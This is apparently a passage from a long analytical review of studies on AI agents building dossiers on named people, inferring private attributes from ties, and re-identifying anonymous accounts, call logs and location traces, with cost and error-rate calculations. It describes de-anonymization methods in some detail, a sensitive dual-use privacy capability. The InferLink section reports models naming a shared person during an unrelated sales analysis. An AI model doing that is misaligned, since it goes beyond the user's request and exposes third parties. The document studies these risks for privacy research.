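Other kinds of networks provide indirect evidence. *When Do LLMs Help With Node Classification?* (2025) reports that information about neighbours improved models' accuracy by 3–10% on datasets where neighbours tend to be alike. These datasets include Cora, a network of research papers that cite one another, and Photo, which links products that people buy together. A citation is a deliberate sign that two papers share a subject, so friendships may well be less informative.

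A person can have too many friends of friends for a language model to read about them all. In one set of experiments in *Actions Speak Louder than Prompts* (2025), descriptions of neighbours' neighbours were too long for the model in five of six datasets. This matters for an attribute such as gender, which friends of friends can reveal better than friends. Where neighbours were alike, models became more accurate with more freedom to explore the network using tools, and did best when they could write their own code to query it.

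Text and ties are also hard to separate. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026), models could identify people's politics from posts that weren't explicitly political. They did better on topics whose participants also tended to join political discussions. A forum post also records a tie to a group, so a model that reads the post may already have some of the information in the tie.

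An agent that can write code could in principle run the older methods itself, including label propagation and the simple vote among neighbours, which *Auditing Privacy Risks in LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks* (2026) still uses to test how much a network reveals. But none of these studies gave an agent a real network of friends and measured how much the network improved the agent's guesses about a private attribute.

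## How much can agents find out about a named person, and at what cost?

In studies of agents that investigate named people, the agent receives only a name and perhaps an employer, and has to find the person's connections itself. These studies are poor at isolating how much a list of friends reveals, but they do measure how much an agent can find out about someone's private life from the outside, and how much money it costs.

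Paleka and colleagues ran the most detailed of these studies, with an agent that writes a dossier on one person using only sources that anyone can query online. Antipov (2026), in *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается*, explains that the agent needs a name and enough other information to tell the person from namesakes. It then works almost without human help. Its sources included social networks, public registers, photographs and commercial databases, including services that search data from past leaks. Such sources can reveal information that people never chose to publish, such as a phone number that is on sale only because a shop's customer records once leaked.

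The study went through ethical review. The researchers have not released the agent's implementation, according to the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026).

### The contest with investigators

Paleka and colleagues compared the agent with three professional private investigators, who charged an average of $72 an hour. The agent and the investigators answered the same 88 questions about the lives of seven volunteers, including their families, romantic relationships and homes. The investigators could use their usual tools, paid databases and AI services.

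Antipov gives the costs and scores. The last column of the table is a rough calculation that assumes an even spread of 12 or 13 questions per volunteer.

| | Average cost per investigation | Questions answered correctly | Cost per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigators, after about four hours | $284 | 55% | $41 |
| Agent, small budget | $16 | 55% | $2.30 |
| Agent, larger budget | $70 | 78% | $7 |

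The agent achieved its eighteenfold saving with the small budget. With the larger one, it did much better than the investigators for a quarter of their fee. The extra $54 bought about three more correct answers per volunteer, at roughly $19 each. That is eight times the price of the earlier ones, but less than half of the investigators' average cost per answer. The agent also correctly answered 15 questions, about one in six, that none of the investigators got right.

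Seven people is a very small sample. A score of 55% on 88 questions would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way if the answers were independent, but they aren't, because one person with a rare surname and talkative relatives can make a dozen questions easy at once. Giving both sides the same questions reduces the effect of this luck on the comparison, but the saving could still have been much larger or smaller than 18 times with another seven volunteers.

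The rules also favored the agent, because the investigators could not interview witnesses, visit places or use some offline sources, as they normally would. The result therefore doesn't show that an agent can replace an investigator on a difficult case. It is more informative about profiling large numbers of people, since nobody would pay for home visits at that scale.

### What the volunteers thought of their dossiers

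In the larger part of the study, agents produced dossiers on about 140 volunteers, of whom 89 read theirs in full and completed a questionnaire. The average dossier had 12,800 words and 12 photographs and cost about $100. The volunteers rated the dossiers' accuracy at 8.2 out of 10 on average. Their median estimate was that a person would need 30 hours to produce something comparable, and 12% doubted that a specialist could do it at all.

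About 27% thought the information could seriously harm them or people around them. When asked about AI assistants in general, 42% said assistants should usually refuse to profile people, and 14% said they should usually help.

About 80% of the volunteers came across at least one particularly striking finding. Antipov describes these as facts the volunteers considered extremely hard to find, and 爱范儿 as facts that shocked people. The median number of surprising findings was 11.

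People's surprise at what an agent finds about them doesn't reliably show that the information was hard to find. Someone who hasn't searched for their own name in ten years may be astonished by the first page of results. The contest is better evidence of difficulty, because professionals looked for the same facts and often failed to find them.

The ratings may not apply to the general public either. A person with a serious secret has good reason not to volunteer, which would make the dossiers look less harmful than they would be in general. But people who are very active online may be more curious about what an agent would find, and there is more to find about them. About 50 people with dossiers did not complete the questionnaire, and their opinions could differ from those of the 89 who did.

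Many of the most personal findings were about volunteers' relationships. The agent wrote that one volunteer's relationship with a current partner might go back to 2017, and that an earlier relationship had lasted from 2017 to 2019. The volunteer confirmed that the overlap "reveals infidelity I thought was well hidden". Another volunteer was surprised to see a link to her father, a colonel, because "neither of us ever wrote this publicly". In a third dossier, the agent described how the volunteer's father had disappeared from the family home years earlier, which most of the volunteer's friends didn't know. In another, the agent found that a relative was in a psychiatric institution.

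The volunteers had agreed to all this, but their partners, parents and other relatives presumably had not.

### Finding a tie and inferring an attribute

For some of these discoveries, the agent had to find a page that recorded the tie, and for others it had to draw a conclusion that no page stated.

The father's disappearance must have been on record somewhere, since no agent could deduce the date and the town from unrelated facts. The colonel's case is less clear. Neither he nor his daughter had published the connection, but a cousin or a local newspaper might have, or the agent might have worked it out by combining several records.

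The agent had to infer the affair from an overlap between two relationships. For that it needed the start date of the current relationship and the start and end dates of the earlier one, none of which is incriminating alone. The least certain date was the start of the current relationship. If that relationship had really begun in 2020, there would have been no overlap, and the dossier would have contained a false accusation built mostly from true facts. Even correct dates would not have proved an affair, because the couple might have agreed to see other people. Only the volunteer's comment shows that the inference was right.

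Somebody may have written down the answers to most questions about family, relationships and homes. The contest is therefore good evidence that agents can find and connect scattered records of people's ties, but much weaker evidence that they can estimate someone's politics or health from the people they know. The agent can go beyond the records, as it did when it inferred the affair and when it decoded the home address from an e-mail domain, but the researchers picked these cases because they were surprising, so the cases don't show how often it succeeds. None of them depends on homophily either, which would mean, for example, inferring a person's affair from affairs among their friends.

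The warehouse owner wants to know whether Rosa belongs to the union. If an old newsletter lists her as a delegate, an agent like this one would have a good chance of finding it. Without such a page, the agent would have to infer whether she is a member from her ties to Malik and Ines, and a high score at finding people's sisters is weak evidence of how well it would do that.

### Errors in a long document

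Almost 97% of the volunteers found at least one error in their dossier. Yet a detailed audit of 20 dossiers found that only about 3% of the statements were false, while the auditors couldn't settle another 2% or so. Both figures can be right because the dossiers are so long. If each statement has a 3% chance of being false, and errors occur independently, the chance of at least one error in n statements is

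1 − 0.97ⁿ

This reaches 97% at about 115 statements. A document of 12,800 words could easily contain 300, of which about nine would be false.

Most errors do little damage, but 13% of the false statements assessed in the study were rated as potentially very harmful, or about one in a dossier with nine false statements. The agent wrongly suggested that one volunteer had exaggerated their achievements, and the volunteer said an accusation like that could end a career. Readers who check a few of the surrounding facts and find them correct have little reason to doubt a false statement like this.

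One of the errors was a false tie. A family had opened a Facebook account for its cat, and the agent took the cat for the volunteer's sister. Any inference from this supposed sister's age, home or friends would have been wrong too.

The error rate can also be much higher than the 3% average for the most sensitive claims, which are the ones someone looking for secrets would rely on. Suppose 270 of the 300 statements are simple facts, such as where someone studied, and 1% of these are false. If the other 30 are inferences about relationships, motives or health, and 21% of them are false, the dossier still has nine errors, or 3% overall.

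### A trial with decoys

If agents treat what they read as true, people might protect themselves by publishing false information. The researchers tried this with one volunteer, using small, reversible changes. They thanked an invented girlfriend in a paper's acknowledgements, changed the volunteer's birth year and home town on a social network, and slightly altered the dates of an internship on LinkedIn.

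The decoys did not mislead the agent. It compared them with other sources and reported in the dossier that the volunteer seemed to be deliberately obscuring some details. According to 爱范儿, only the invented girlfriend had any effect, making the agent spend 5% more of its budget on checking. That would add about $5 to a typical $100 dossier.

The other decoys failed, which isn't surprising. A false birth year conflicts with every page that implies the true one, such as a list of school leavers. An invented girlfriend contradicts nothing, which may be why she took longer to dismiss. But a real partner would usually have friends, a job and an account of her own, and the lack of these can expose an invented one. Friend lists can expose an invented friendship in the same way, because it is missing from the other person's list, where a hidden friendship would still appear.

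The trial covered one person and a few mild decoys, so it can't show whether a larger or better-planned set would work. A cheaper agent with less time to compare sources might also be easier to fool. Decoys also carry a risk, because they gave the agent something new to report, namely that the volunteer had something to hide. An agent that treats inconsistent dates as concealment could also cast suspicion on someone who had just mistyped a date.

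### A shorter profile for under $3

Many people who want information about a stranger would need less than a 12,800-word dossier. Chen and colleagues built a faster agent, IcebergExplorer, that starts from a full name and an affiliation, such as a university. They report that it reaches over 90% factual accuracy within ten minutes, costs less than $3 a person, and did better than human analysts.

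Chen and colleagues sort what it finds into three tiers:

- Directly identifiable information is stated outright on a page, such as an e-mail address or a phone number.
- Contextually inferred information is implied by a single source, as when a complaint about a hook turn suggests that the writer lives in Melbourne.
- Aggregated information comes from combining several sources and does not appear in any of them.

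The tiers roughly match the distinction between finding and inferring. Rosa's phone number on a sports club's website belongs to the first tier. A post in which she thanks everyone who "stood outside with us in the rain" during a strike belongs to the second, because it implies something about her. If her post gives only the date, and a newspaper article reports that only union members were on the picket line that day, the conclusion that she is a union member belongs to the third.

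A single accuracy figure for a whole profile depends on how much of the profile comes from each tier. An agent that collected mainly phone numbers and job titles could exceed 90% accuracy without inferring anything difficult. Chen and colleagues treat the number of facts and their sensitivity as separate measures of an attacker's success. This is sensible because an accurate profile can reveal nothing its subject would mind others knowing.

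The cost also depends on the person being profiled. Academics, like the volunteers in Chen and colleagues' test, tend to leave orderly public records of their employers, co-authors and conferences. A warehouse worker may have a much thinner record, or share a common name with several people in the same city. Profiling such a person could take longer than ten minutes, and a ten-minute profile might contain more mistakes.

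Much of the material comes from organisations the person belongs to. Universities, employers and community groups publish newsletters, staff pages and lists of prizewinners, usually to promote or record their own activities. Each one links a person to a group, and the person often can't get it removed. Chen and colleagues also studied the 2,159 comments on a social media post about AI search tools that had compiled students' data without permission. Many commenters felt violated and helpless, although the individual facts, such as names and schools, were often already public.

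### What a phone's owner gives away

An app on someone's phone can have much better relational data than a stranger on the web. In *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (Radway, Robert and colleagues, 2026), 465 participants installed Priva-See, an app that asks for access to contacts, calendar, photos and location, and on iPhones also to reminders. The app sends language models whatever data the user allows, and the models guess at sensitive characteristics and explain each guess. The participants then rated the guesses, and the system deleted their data afterwards.

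Priva-See follows a fixed series of steps and doesn't search the web, so it is not an agent in the sense that the other two systems are. It is closer to what an advertising company might do with data that users have already agreed to share.

The contact list is the most direct record of ties, and people often label the ties themselves. Radway and colleagues noticed that users put the context of a relationship in the field meant for a contact's employer, as in "John Smith, Tinder", which records how the two met. An analyst with only a call log would have to infer from the pattern of calls that they were dating. A calendar can add when two people see each other, and a photo can show them together.

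Participants rated 48.8% of the inferences as accurate and another 16.7% as somewhat accurate. Many of the inferences were about people close to the user, and these people had not installed the app or agreed to anything. Omar never joined a social network, but he could appear in this data if a friend saved his name in their phone and put his doctor's appointment in their calendar because they were driving him there.

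Ratings of inferences about other people may be unreliable. Participants know whether they themselves are religious or in debt, but may only think they know this about a friend. Vague statements are also easier to accept than specific ones. "You care about your health" could apply to almost anyone with a gym appointment in their calendar, so naming a specific illness would be a much stronger test.

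Radway and colleagues argue, with good reason, that their results understate the risk. The app uploaded only ten photos and the phone's current location, not its location history. The text analysis used Llama 3.3, which is small enough to run on the university's modest computing cluster and well behind the best models available now. A data broker could use a stronger model and years of records. Seeing the inferences significantly changed what participants said they would share in future, which suggests they took the demonstration seriously.

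### Why the percentages can't be ranked

The percentages for IcebergExplorer, Paleka and colleagues' agent, and Priva-See measure different things, so they don't show how the three compare as profilers.

| Study | Data | What the score measures | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paleka and colleagues, contest | Online sources | Set questions answered correctly | 55% for $16, 78% for $70 |
| Paleka and colleagues, audit | Online sources | Statements in the dossier that are false | About 3% |
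| Chen and colleagues | Online sources on researchers | Facts in the profile that are correct | Over 90% |
| Radway and colleagues | Data on the user's phone | Inferences that users rated accurate | 48.8%, plus 16.7% somewhat accurate |

The contest comes closest to measuring recall, because the researchers chose the questions and the agent lost marks for everything it failed to find. The audit and IcebergExplorer's score are closer to precision, because they count only what the agent chose to write. An agent can therefore improve its score by leaving out anything doubtful.

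Suppose there are 20 facts about Rosa that someone might want to know. A cautious agent reports five of them, all correctly, so its precision is 100% and its recall is 25%. A bolder agent makes 18 claims and gets 14 right, so its precision is 78% and its recall is 70%. The bolder agent reveals almost three times as many facts about her, but it would rank below the cautious agent if the two were compared on precision alone.

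The claims also differ in difficulty. Someone's employer is usually listed on a web page, while Priva-See had to infer traits that its users might never have written down. Its score of 48.8% is an average across attributes, and that score could be impressive for rare illnesses but poor for whether someone likes to travel. Without the base rate of each attribute, it isn't possible to say how much better than guessing the system was.

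The two agents can be compared more safely on cost, although their products are very different.

### The cost of a list of 10,000 people

The effect of agents on practical obscurity is clearest for a long list of people. The table shows the price of 10,000 profiles of each kind.

| Type of profile | Cost per person | Cost for 10,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Short profile by IcebergExplorer | $3 | $30,000 |
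| Dossier by Paleka and colleagues' agent | $100 | $1 million |
| Human work comparable to the dossier | About $2,200 | About $22 million |

The human figure multiplies the volunteers' median estimate of 30 hours by the investigators' average rate of $72 an hour. It is less reliable than the contest because the volunteers may misjudge how fast a professional works. But even if they overestimated the time threefold, the list would still cost over $7 million.

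Time matters as much as money. If each dossier takes 30 hours, 150 investigators would need a year to compile 10,000 of them. IcebergExplorer takes ten minutes per dossier, so it would need about 70 days to compile the same number one at a time, or 17 hours with 100 copies running at once.

Lower costs also make more people worth investigating, because many more people can afford the payment a blackmailer needs to break even. Suppose a blackmailer expects one target in 100 to pay. That payment has to cover the cost of 100 investigations, which is $220,000 with human investigators, $10,000 with full dossiers and $300 with short profiles.

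A buyer may not need full dossiers on everyone either. Short profiles of all 10,000 people and dossiers on only the 500 who looked most interesting would cost $80,000 in total. The buyer would use the short profiles to choose those 500, so errors in the profiles would affect who received closer attention, and the people affected would never learn that they were on a list.

None of these prices includes checking the results. The 10,000 dossiers would contain 128 million words, which would take one person more than four working years to read at 250 words a minute. At the investigators' rate, that reading alone would cost about $600,000. Half an hour of checking for each short profile would cost $36, 12 times as much as producing it.

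A user who checks the dossiers must therefore still pay for a lot of human labour, while one who doesn't pays only for the computing. If each dossier had 300 statements, the full set would contain about 90,000 false statements at the study's error rates, and nearly 12,000 of those could seriously harm someone.

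## Can agents and networks show who an unnamed person is?

The agents in those studies started with a person's name. Many sensitive records, such as anonymous accounts or call logs with random codes in place of phone numbers, don't include one. Removing names protects people only if nobody can work out whose record is whose, and a person's connections, writing and movements can each reveal who they are.

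### Why a pattern of ties is distinctive

Suppose the warehouse publishes a map of which staff phone one another, with a random code in place of each name. A colleague knows that Rosa phones four people at work. Dozens of others may do the same, so this alone doesn't identify her. But the colleague also knows how many people each of Rosa's four contacts phones. If each number can be anything from 1 to 10, there are 715 possible combinations. Some are much more common than others, but in a workplace of a few hundred, many people will have a combination that nobody else has.

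*The effect of distant connections on node anonymity in complex networks* (de Jong, van der Loo and Takes, 2024) counted how many members of real networks were unique when an observer knew only a member's direct ties and the ties among those contacts. Adding everything two steps away raised the unique share by 24 percentage points on average, and by 65 points in one network of 2,539 people. Extending this to five steps added only about 4 points more. Knowing that someone is tied to a unique person may also be enough to single them out.

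These figures are for an observer with exact knowledge. But Rosa's phone calls and online friendships will overlap only partly, so a practical method has to work despite many mismatches.

### Spreading from a few known matches

The method in *De-anonymizing Social Networks* identifies unnamed people by comparing two whole networks, one with names and one without. It starts with a few people, called seeds, whose place in both networks is already known, and uses them to recognise their neighbours.

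Suppose someone has a list of friendships, with names, from a photo-sharing site and already knows that Malik is code 17 on the warehouse map and Ines is code 42. Rosa is friends with both on the site. Each unmatched code's score is the number of its ties to 17 and 42 divided by the square root of its total number of ties.

| Code | Ties to 17 and 42 | All ties | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88 | 2 | 4 | 1.00 |
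| 23 | 1 | 4 | 0.50 |
| 61 | 2 | 25 | 0.40 |

The division stops a supervisor who phones everyone, such as code 61, from looking like a good match for everyone. The method accepts code 88 as Rosa only if its score is clearly higher than the second best, and if the same comparison in reverse, starting from code 88, gives Rosa as the best match. The method then uses Rosa as a known match to help identify her other friends. As matches accumulate, it revisits earlier ones and can change them.

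Narayanan and Shmatikov tested this with 3.3 million Flickr accounts as the named network and 224,000 Twitter accounts as the anonymous one. They checked the results against about 27,000 pairs of accounts that seemed to belong to the same person because their names or usernames matched. The method started with 150 of these pairs as seeds and otherwise used only the ties between accounts. It matched 30.8% of the pairs correctly and 12.1% incorrectly, and made no match for the other 57%. These percentages give more weight to accounts with many ties, so they mainly describe active users.

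The often-quoted error rate of 12% is a share of all the known pairs. About 28% of the matches the method made were wrong. That is too many to justify accusing anyone, but the result is still striking because the method used no names, posts or places, and less than 15% of these users' relationships appeared in both networks.

In tests on parts of a single network, the process spread through much of the network only above a threshold of somewhere between 15 and 45 seeds. With fewer seeds, it stopped after a few dozen correct matches. *Link Prediction by De-anonymization* (2011), which describes how a team used the same approach to win a data-science contest, compares this to an epidemic that either dies out or takes hold.

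### Recognising someone from their calls

Matching two networks this way depends on finding the same friendships in both. A person's habits of contact can also be recognisable when every code has changed. *Interaction data are identifiable even across long periods of time* (Creţu, Monti and colleagues, 2022) showed this with the call and text records of 43,606 mobile phone subscribers.

For each subscriber and week, their software summarised behaviour such as the number of calls and texts, how they were spread among contacts, and the time between them. A graph neural network turned this summary, and those of the subscriber's contacts, into a list of numbers. The researchers trained it on sets of three weekly records, two from one person and one from somebody else, to minimise

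max(0, d(same person) − d(different people) + λ)

where d is the distance between two lists and λ is a safety margin. If λ is 0.2, distances of 0.3 and 0.9 give a penalty of 0, and the network needs no correction. Distances of 0.3 and 0.4 give a penalty of 0.1, so training pushes the two people's lists further apart.

The researchers then took a later week of a subscriber's records and looked for the closest list among all 43,606.

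| Records available | Ranked first, one week later | In the top ten, one week later | Ranked first, 20 weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person's own calls and texts | 14.7% | 34.7% | 5.8% |
| Also those of their contacts | 52.4% | 77.2% | 24.3% |

A random guess would be right once in 43,606 attempts, so even 5.8% accuracy shows that people's habits persist. Accuracy dipped in weeks with a national holiday, which suggests that the method relies on weekly routines. Because these routines persist, a company can't make old call records anonymous just by giving everyone new codes each month.

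The test favoured the method because every person it looked for was in the dataset and it always gave an answer. Because it always answered, almost half of its first choices were wrong even in the best case. Reaching 52.4% also requires the call records of a person's contacts, which a phone company has but a thief with one stolen phone does not. Creţu and colleagues also tested the method on Bluetooth records of which students had been near one another. They recognised 26.4% of the students from direct encounters alone, but had only 587 candidates to choose from.

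### Matching accounts by what people write

Language models made it possible to do something similar with ordinary text. Lermen and colleagues built a method in which a model first extracts clues, such as profession or city, from a person's posts. Software then searches for the candidates whose summaries are most similar. A model picks the most likely candidate, and a stronger model checks the choice and gives a confidence score. The method names someone only if the score reaches a chosen threshold.

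Their main test was to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the same people's accounts among about 89,000 active users of Hacker News, a technology forum. They knew the correct matches because these people had linked to LinkedIn from their forum accounts. The researchers removed those links, names and other direct identifiers before the test. The table shows recall at the confidence threshold that gives 90% precision.

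| Candidates | Full method | Search alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 68.3% | 47.6% |
| 10,000 | 63.2% | 40.3% |
| 89,000 | 55.2% | 26.6% |
| 1 million (extrapolated) | 45.1% | 12.1% |

The full method's recall falls by about 9 percentage points with each tenfold increase in candidates, so a large pool protects people less than one might expect. At the stricter 99% precision level, the paper gives recall among all 89,000 candidates as 45.1% in one place and 33.0% in another.

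For comparison, the researchers adapted an older technique that Narayanan and Shmatikov had used to identify people from film ratings. The adapted version compared 332 features, such as employers, cities and programming languages, and reached only 0.1% recall at 90% precision. The comparison somewhat favors the new method, because the older technique was designed for tables of ratings, not for features extracted from free text.

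Two further tests split people's Reddit histories in half and measured how well the method could match the halves. When the halves were separated by a year, the method matched about a third of users at 99% precision, from a pool of 10,000. When it had only people's film reviews from different forums, recall at 90% precision was 8.5% overall, but 48.1% for people who had discussed at least ten of the same films in both halves.

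In all of these tests, the right account was among the candidates, but many anonymous writers have no account on the other site. This lowers precision just as a low base rate does. Suppose a method finds half of the true matches and gives a wrong name for 5% of all profiles. If every profile has a match, 91% of the names it gives are right. If only one profile in ten does, 50% are right.

Lermen and colleagues estimate that, with a very strict threshold, their method would still find 9% of the matchable Reddit users at 90% precision, even if only one profile in 10,000 had a match. That would require at most about one wrong match per million unmatched profiles, but they tested only 5,000 such profiles. A single error among them would have reduced the estimated precision to about 4%, so this estimate is much less reliable than the others.

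### Searching the open web

An agent with web access doesn't need a prepared list of candidates. In a separate test by Lermen and colleagues, an agent received descriptions of 338 Hacker News users and correctly named 226 (67%). It named the wrong person for 25 and gave up on most of the rest, at a cost of $1–4 per profile. But these users had all published their real identities, and the researchers say their profiles, even after editing, are much easier to identify than most anonymous accounts.

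Tests of newer models face the same difficulty. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) tested agents on 822 artificial interviews, created from public information about real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit. The best agents identified 47–48% of these people. Three models could identify 15–28% without searching, because they had learned about them in training. For the six search agents with the most reliable confidence ratings, 89–97% of high-confidence names were right.

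Wen and Li also examined 1,250 real interviews that the AI company Anthropic had published with the names removed, and found 43 plausible matches (3.4%). This result isn't directly comparable with the one for artificial interviews, because the real interviews had no answer key and the researchers used a smaller model for at least part of that work. But 3.4% is probably closer to what such an agent would achieve on ordinary people who talk about their jobs, since the artificial interviews contained facts known to be on the web, while many real interviewees may have said nothing that appears on any page.

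### Identification that nobody requested

An agent may also identify someone while doing unrelated work. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* with a benchmark called InferLink. Each case has two invented tables of ten records, one anonymous and one not, with exactly one person in both. The tables share five columns, two of which contain unusual details that can single that person out.

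In the harmless version of one case, the user asks whether customers who write many product reviews also spend more. In another, the user asks the agent to find anyone who appears in both tables. The table below shows how often the agents identified the shared person in 60 cases of each kind.

| Model | Harmless request | Request to find a match |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 8 | 51 |
| Claude 4.5 | 46 | 55 |
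| o4-mini | 24 | 29 |

GPT-5 could make these matches, but it usually didn't unless the user asked. Claude 4.5 made most of them whether or not the user asked. An employee who asks only for a sales report could therefore receive the name of a customer who had written an anonymous review.

The harmless requests gave the agents a reason to compare the tables, because Ko and colleagues kept only tasks that needed both. The tables were also tiny, and each pair always contained a match. The results show that unrequested identification happens and varies greatly between models, but they can't show how often it would happen in an office with thousands of messy records.

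In a larger test, the same researchers gave agents the anonymous film-rating histories of 1,000 Netflix users, plus a few slightly altered ratings by one of those users. From just two ratings, GPT-5 found the right user 79% of the time, compared with 56–60% for the older technique designed for this task and 53% for Claude 4.5. With eight ratings, every method was right at least 97% of the time. The main change is that the agents needed only a general description of the task, whereas experts had to design and tune the older technique.

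### Names from places

Location records rarely include names, but a phone is usually at its owner's home overnight. In a 2007 study by Krumm, software used this pattern to name about 5% of 172 drivers from their GPS records. Thees, Müller and Templ (2026), in *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification*, applied the same idea using agents, with 43 volunteers in Switzerland.

In one study, researchers simulated three weeks of phone locations around each volunteer's real home and workplace, if they had one. The agents used the times of day the phone was at each location to estimate where the person lived and worked. They then looked for people publicly associated with those places and checked the most likely candidate against other sources. They stopped if the evidence was too weak, as it often was for large blocks of flats.

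The agents correctly named 18 of the 43 volunteers. After checking by hand, the researchers judged that only 25 could be identified from public sources, and the agents named 72% of those. They gave 19 names in total, and one was wrong. Each attempt took 17 minutes and cost $2.24 on average.

With only 19 names, the true precision could be well below the observed 95%. The simulation also left out much of what makes real location data messier and more revealing, such as regular visits to a club with a public member list. About half of the volunteers lived in single-household buildings, and 19 were in a public residential register, so results could be worse in a city of tower blocks or a country with fewer public records.

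### Which results depend on ties?

These studies all identify people, but only two of them do it mainly from ties between people.

| Study | Evidence | Role of ties between people |
|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and Shmatikov | Follows and contacts | The only evidence |
| Creţu and colleagues | Calls, texts and Bluetooth encounters | Central, along with timing and frequency |
| Lermen and colleagues | Posts and career details | Only where the text mentions them |
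| Wen and Li | Interviews | Slight, with other people's names removed |
| Ko and colleagues, InferLink | Invented records | Not tested |
| Ko and colleagues, Netflix | Film ratings | None, but ratings are ties to films |
| Thees and colleagues | Homes and workplaces | None, but a trace records ties to places |

The distinction depends partly on how the data is described. *Privacy and uniqueness of neighborhoods in social networks* notes that places can be treated as nodes in a network, linked to the people who visit them. But Thees and colleagues looked up a home address and didn't compare people's whole patterns of places.

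The evidence that friendships alone can identify someone comes from specialised software, while the evidence about agents comes mostly from text and places. None of these studies tested whether an agent could identify people in an anonymous social network. The Netflix result makes it plausible that an agent could run the 2009 method itself, but the Netflix test had 1,000 candidates and no friendships. Lermen and colleagues left the names of connected people in their descriptions, which may have helped the open-web agent, but they didn't measure how much.

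One of their Reddit tests does compare ties to groups directly with text, and the text was far more revealing. The older technique used only the list of forums each person had posted in, and at 90% precision it identified almost nobody. The language models read what people had written there and identified most of them. A better method might get more from the list of forums.

### From an anonymous record to a named person

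An inference such as "the writer of this account is probably a union member" affects no particular person until the writer is identified. Narayanan and Shmatikov note that a successful match attaches a name to every sensitive attribute already in the record. In their model, the attacker's belief about an attribute depends on the probability of each match, and the same applies when there is only one suspect.

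Suppose an agent is 90% sure that Rosa writes the anonymous account that complains about the warehouse, and the account says that its owner belongs to the union. If the match is wrong, her chance of being a member is the 10% base rate. Her overall probability is then

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.91

If the account never mentions the union, and the agent only infers membership from other posts with 80% confidence, the probability that Rosa is a member is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73. Identifying the account as Rosa's can turn an unnamed person's statement into a fact about her, but it can't make an inferred attribute more certain.

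A wrong match can still reveal the right attribute. In the test with Flickr and Twitter, 41% of the wrong matches led to an account directly connected to the right one, and 55% led to one with the same stated location. Since connected people tend to be alike, someone who mistakes a close friend's account for Rosa's may still guess her politics correctly.

Identifying a person usually exposes much more than the attribute someone was looking for. Ko and colleagues gave an agent 40 search histories that AOL had released without names in 2006, chosen because they repeatedly mentioned the same places, jobs or interests. For ten of them, the agent proposed an identity that the researchers could confirm from public evidence, which linked searches about illness, debt, lawsuits and family crises to named people. Similarly, Thees and colleagues describe how adding a name to a location trace turns it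 into a "movement diary" that can include a weekly restaurant visit or a child's football practice.

If the match is wrong, all of this becomes false information about the named person. The searches or journeys would still be consistent with each other, so only checking them against independent facts about that person could reveal the mistake.

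## How often are such inferences wrong, and for whom?

A method can rank people well and still produce a list that is mostly wrong. Suppose a government uses contact lists copied from phones to find members of a banned religious group in a region of one million people, 5% of whom are members. The method flags 80% of members and 10% of everyone else.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | All |
|---|---|---|---|
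| Members | 40,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Others | 95,000 | 855,000 | 950,000 |
| All | 135,000 | 865,000 | 1,000,000 |

Precision follows from the recall, the false positive rate and the base rate:

(0.8 × 0.05) / (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) ≈ 0.30

About seven in ten people on the list don't belong to the group. The list is still informative, because someone on it is six times as likely to be a member as a random resident is.

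If the scores of members and non-members follow bell curves of equal width, these rates correspond to an AUC of about 0.93. That is better than the 0.88 for predicting men's sexual orientation from Facebook Likes. But this region has 19 non-members for every member, so even with high recall and a small false alarm rate, most of the people named are non-members.

The government could raise the threshold. On the same bell curves, a threshold that flags only 40% of members wrongly flags about 0.9% of the others. Precision rises to 71%, but the government would miss 30,000 members.

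It could also keep the original list and have an agent investigate all 135,000 people, which would cost about $400,000 at $3 each. The result depends on whether the agent finds new evidence. Suppose it confirms 70% of the members on the list and wrongly confirms 10% of the others. Precision then rises to 75%, and the agent finds more members than the stricter threshold would. But if the agent mostly looks at the same friends again, it might confirm 95% of the members and 80% of the others.

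| Approach | Members on the list | Others on the list | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original threshold | 40,000 | 95,000 | 30% |
| Stricter threshold | 20,000 | 8,300 | 71% |
| Agent with new evidence | 28,000 | 9,500 | 75% |
| Agent with mostly the same evidence | 38,000 | 76,000 | 33% |

The second kind of check adds little for the same reason that Nora's three friends from the bakery counted as roughly one piece of evidence. For many people, the agent will find no evidence either way. If the government keeps them on the list, the check will remove few of the errors.

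### Where the errors come from

The 80% and 10% rates would have to come from a test, and researchers usually test on people who have declared the attribute. Members of a banned group have good reason to hide their membership, and they may also avoid being seen together. If the method finds only 40% of these members, the list contains 20,000 of them and the same 95,000 other people, so precision falls to 17%.

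What people say about themselves can also be false. In the Reddit data that Yu and colleagues used to compare models, some users labelled as 99 years old were discussing the video game Minecraft. The researchers removed such cases by hand, but a less obvious lie would have stayed in the data and been treated as the correct answer.

A tie may not mean what the method assumes. The warehouse's personnel manager might phone Malik and Ines more often than any union member does, because she negotiates with them. Ties also stay on record after relationships end, since few people delete a former colleague's number or leave a group they no longer read. When a family of four shares a tablet, one record can combine all their ties.

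An agent can also confuse Rosa with another woman of the same name and attribute all of that woman's friends to her. Work that looks reliable can still contain such errors. Nearly all of the highly rated dossiers by Paleka and colleagues, for example, contained a mistake.

### Guesses from a name and a picture

When a language model has little evidence about a person, it can still answer by relying on stereotypes. To test this, Alizadeh and colleagues gave web-browsing models only an X username or a link to the profile and asked for the person's age group, gender, socioeconomic status and politics.

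The researchers invented 48 accounts, one for each combination of four age groups, two genders, three socioeconomic levels and two political orientations. GPT-4o wrote 30 posts for each account, and research assistants published them over 15 days. The second dataset came from a 2018 survey in which 1,901 people gave their Twitter names and described themselves. Of these accounts, 1,384 still existed under the same name. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the form of request the researchers chose for their main results.

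| Attribute | Invented: GPT-4o | Invented: o3 | Invented: Llama | Real: GPT-4o | Real: o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | 45 | 31 | 24 | 72 | 90 |
| Gender | 93 | 93 | 41 | 78 | 79 |
| Socioeconomic status | 52 | 41 | 45 | 88 | 65 |
| Politics | 48 | 52 | 52 | 59 | 42 |

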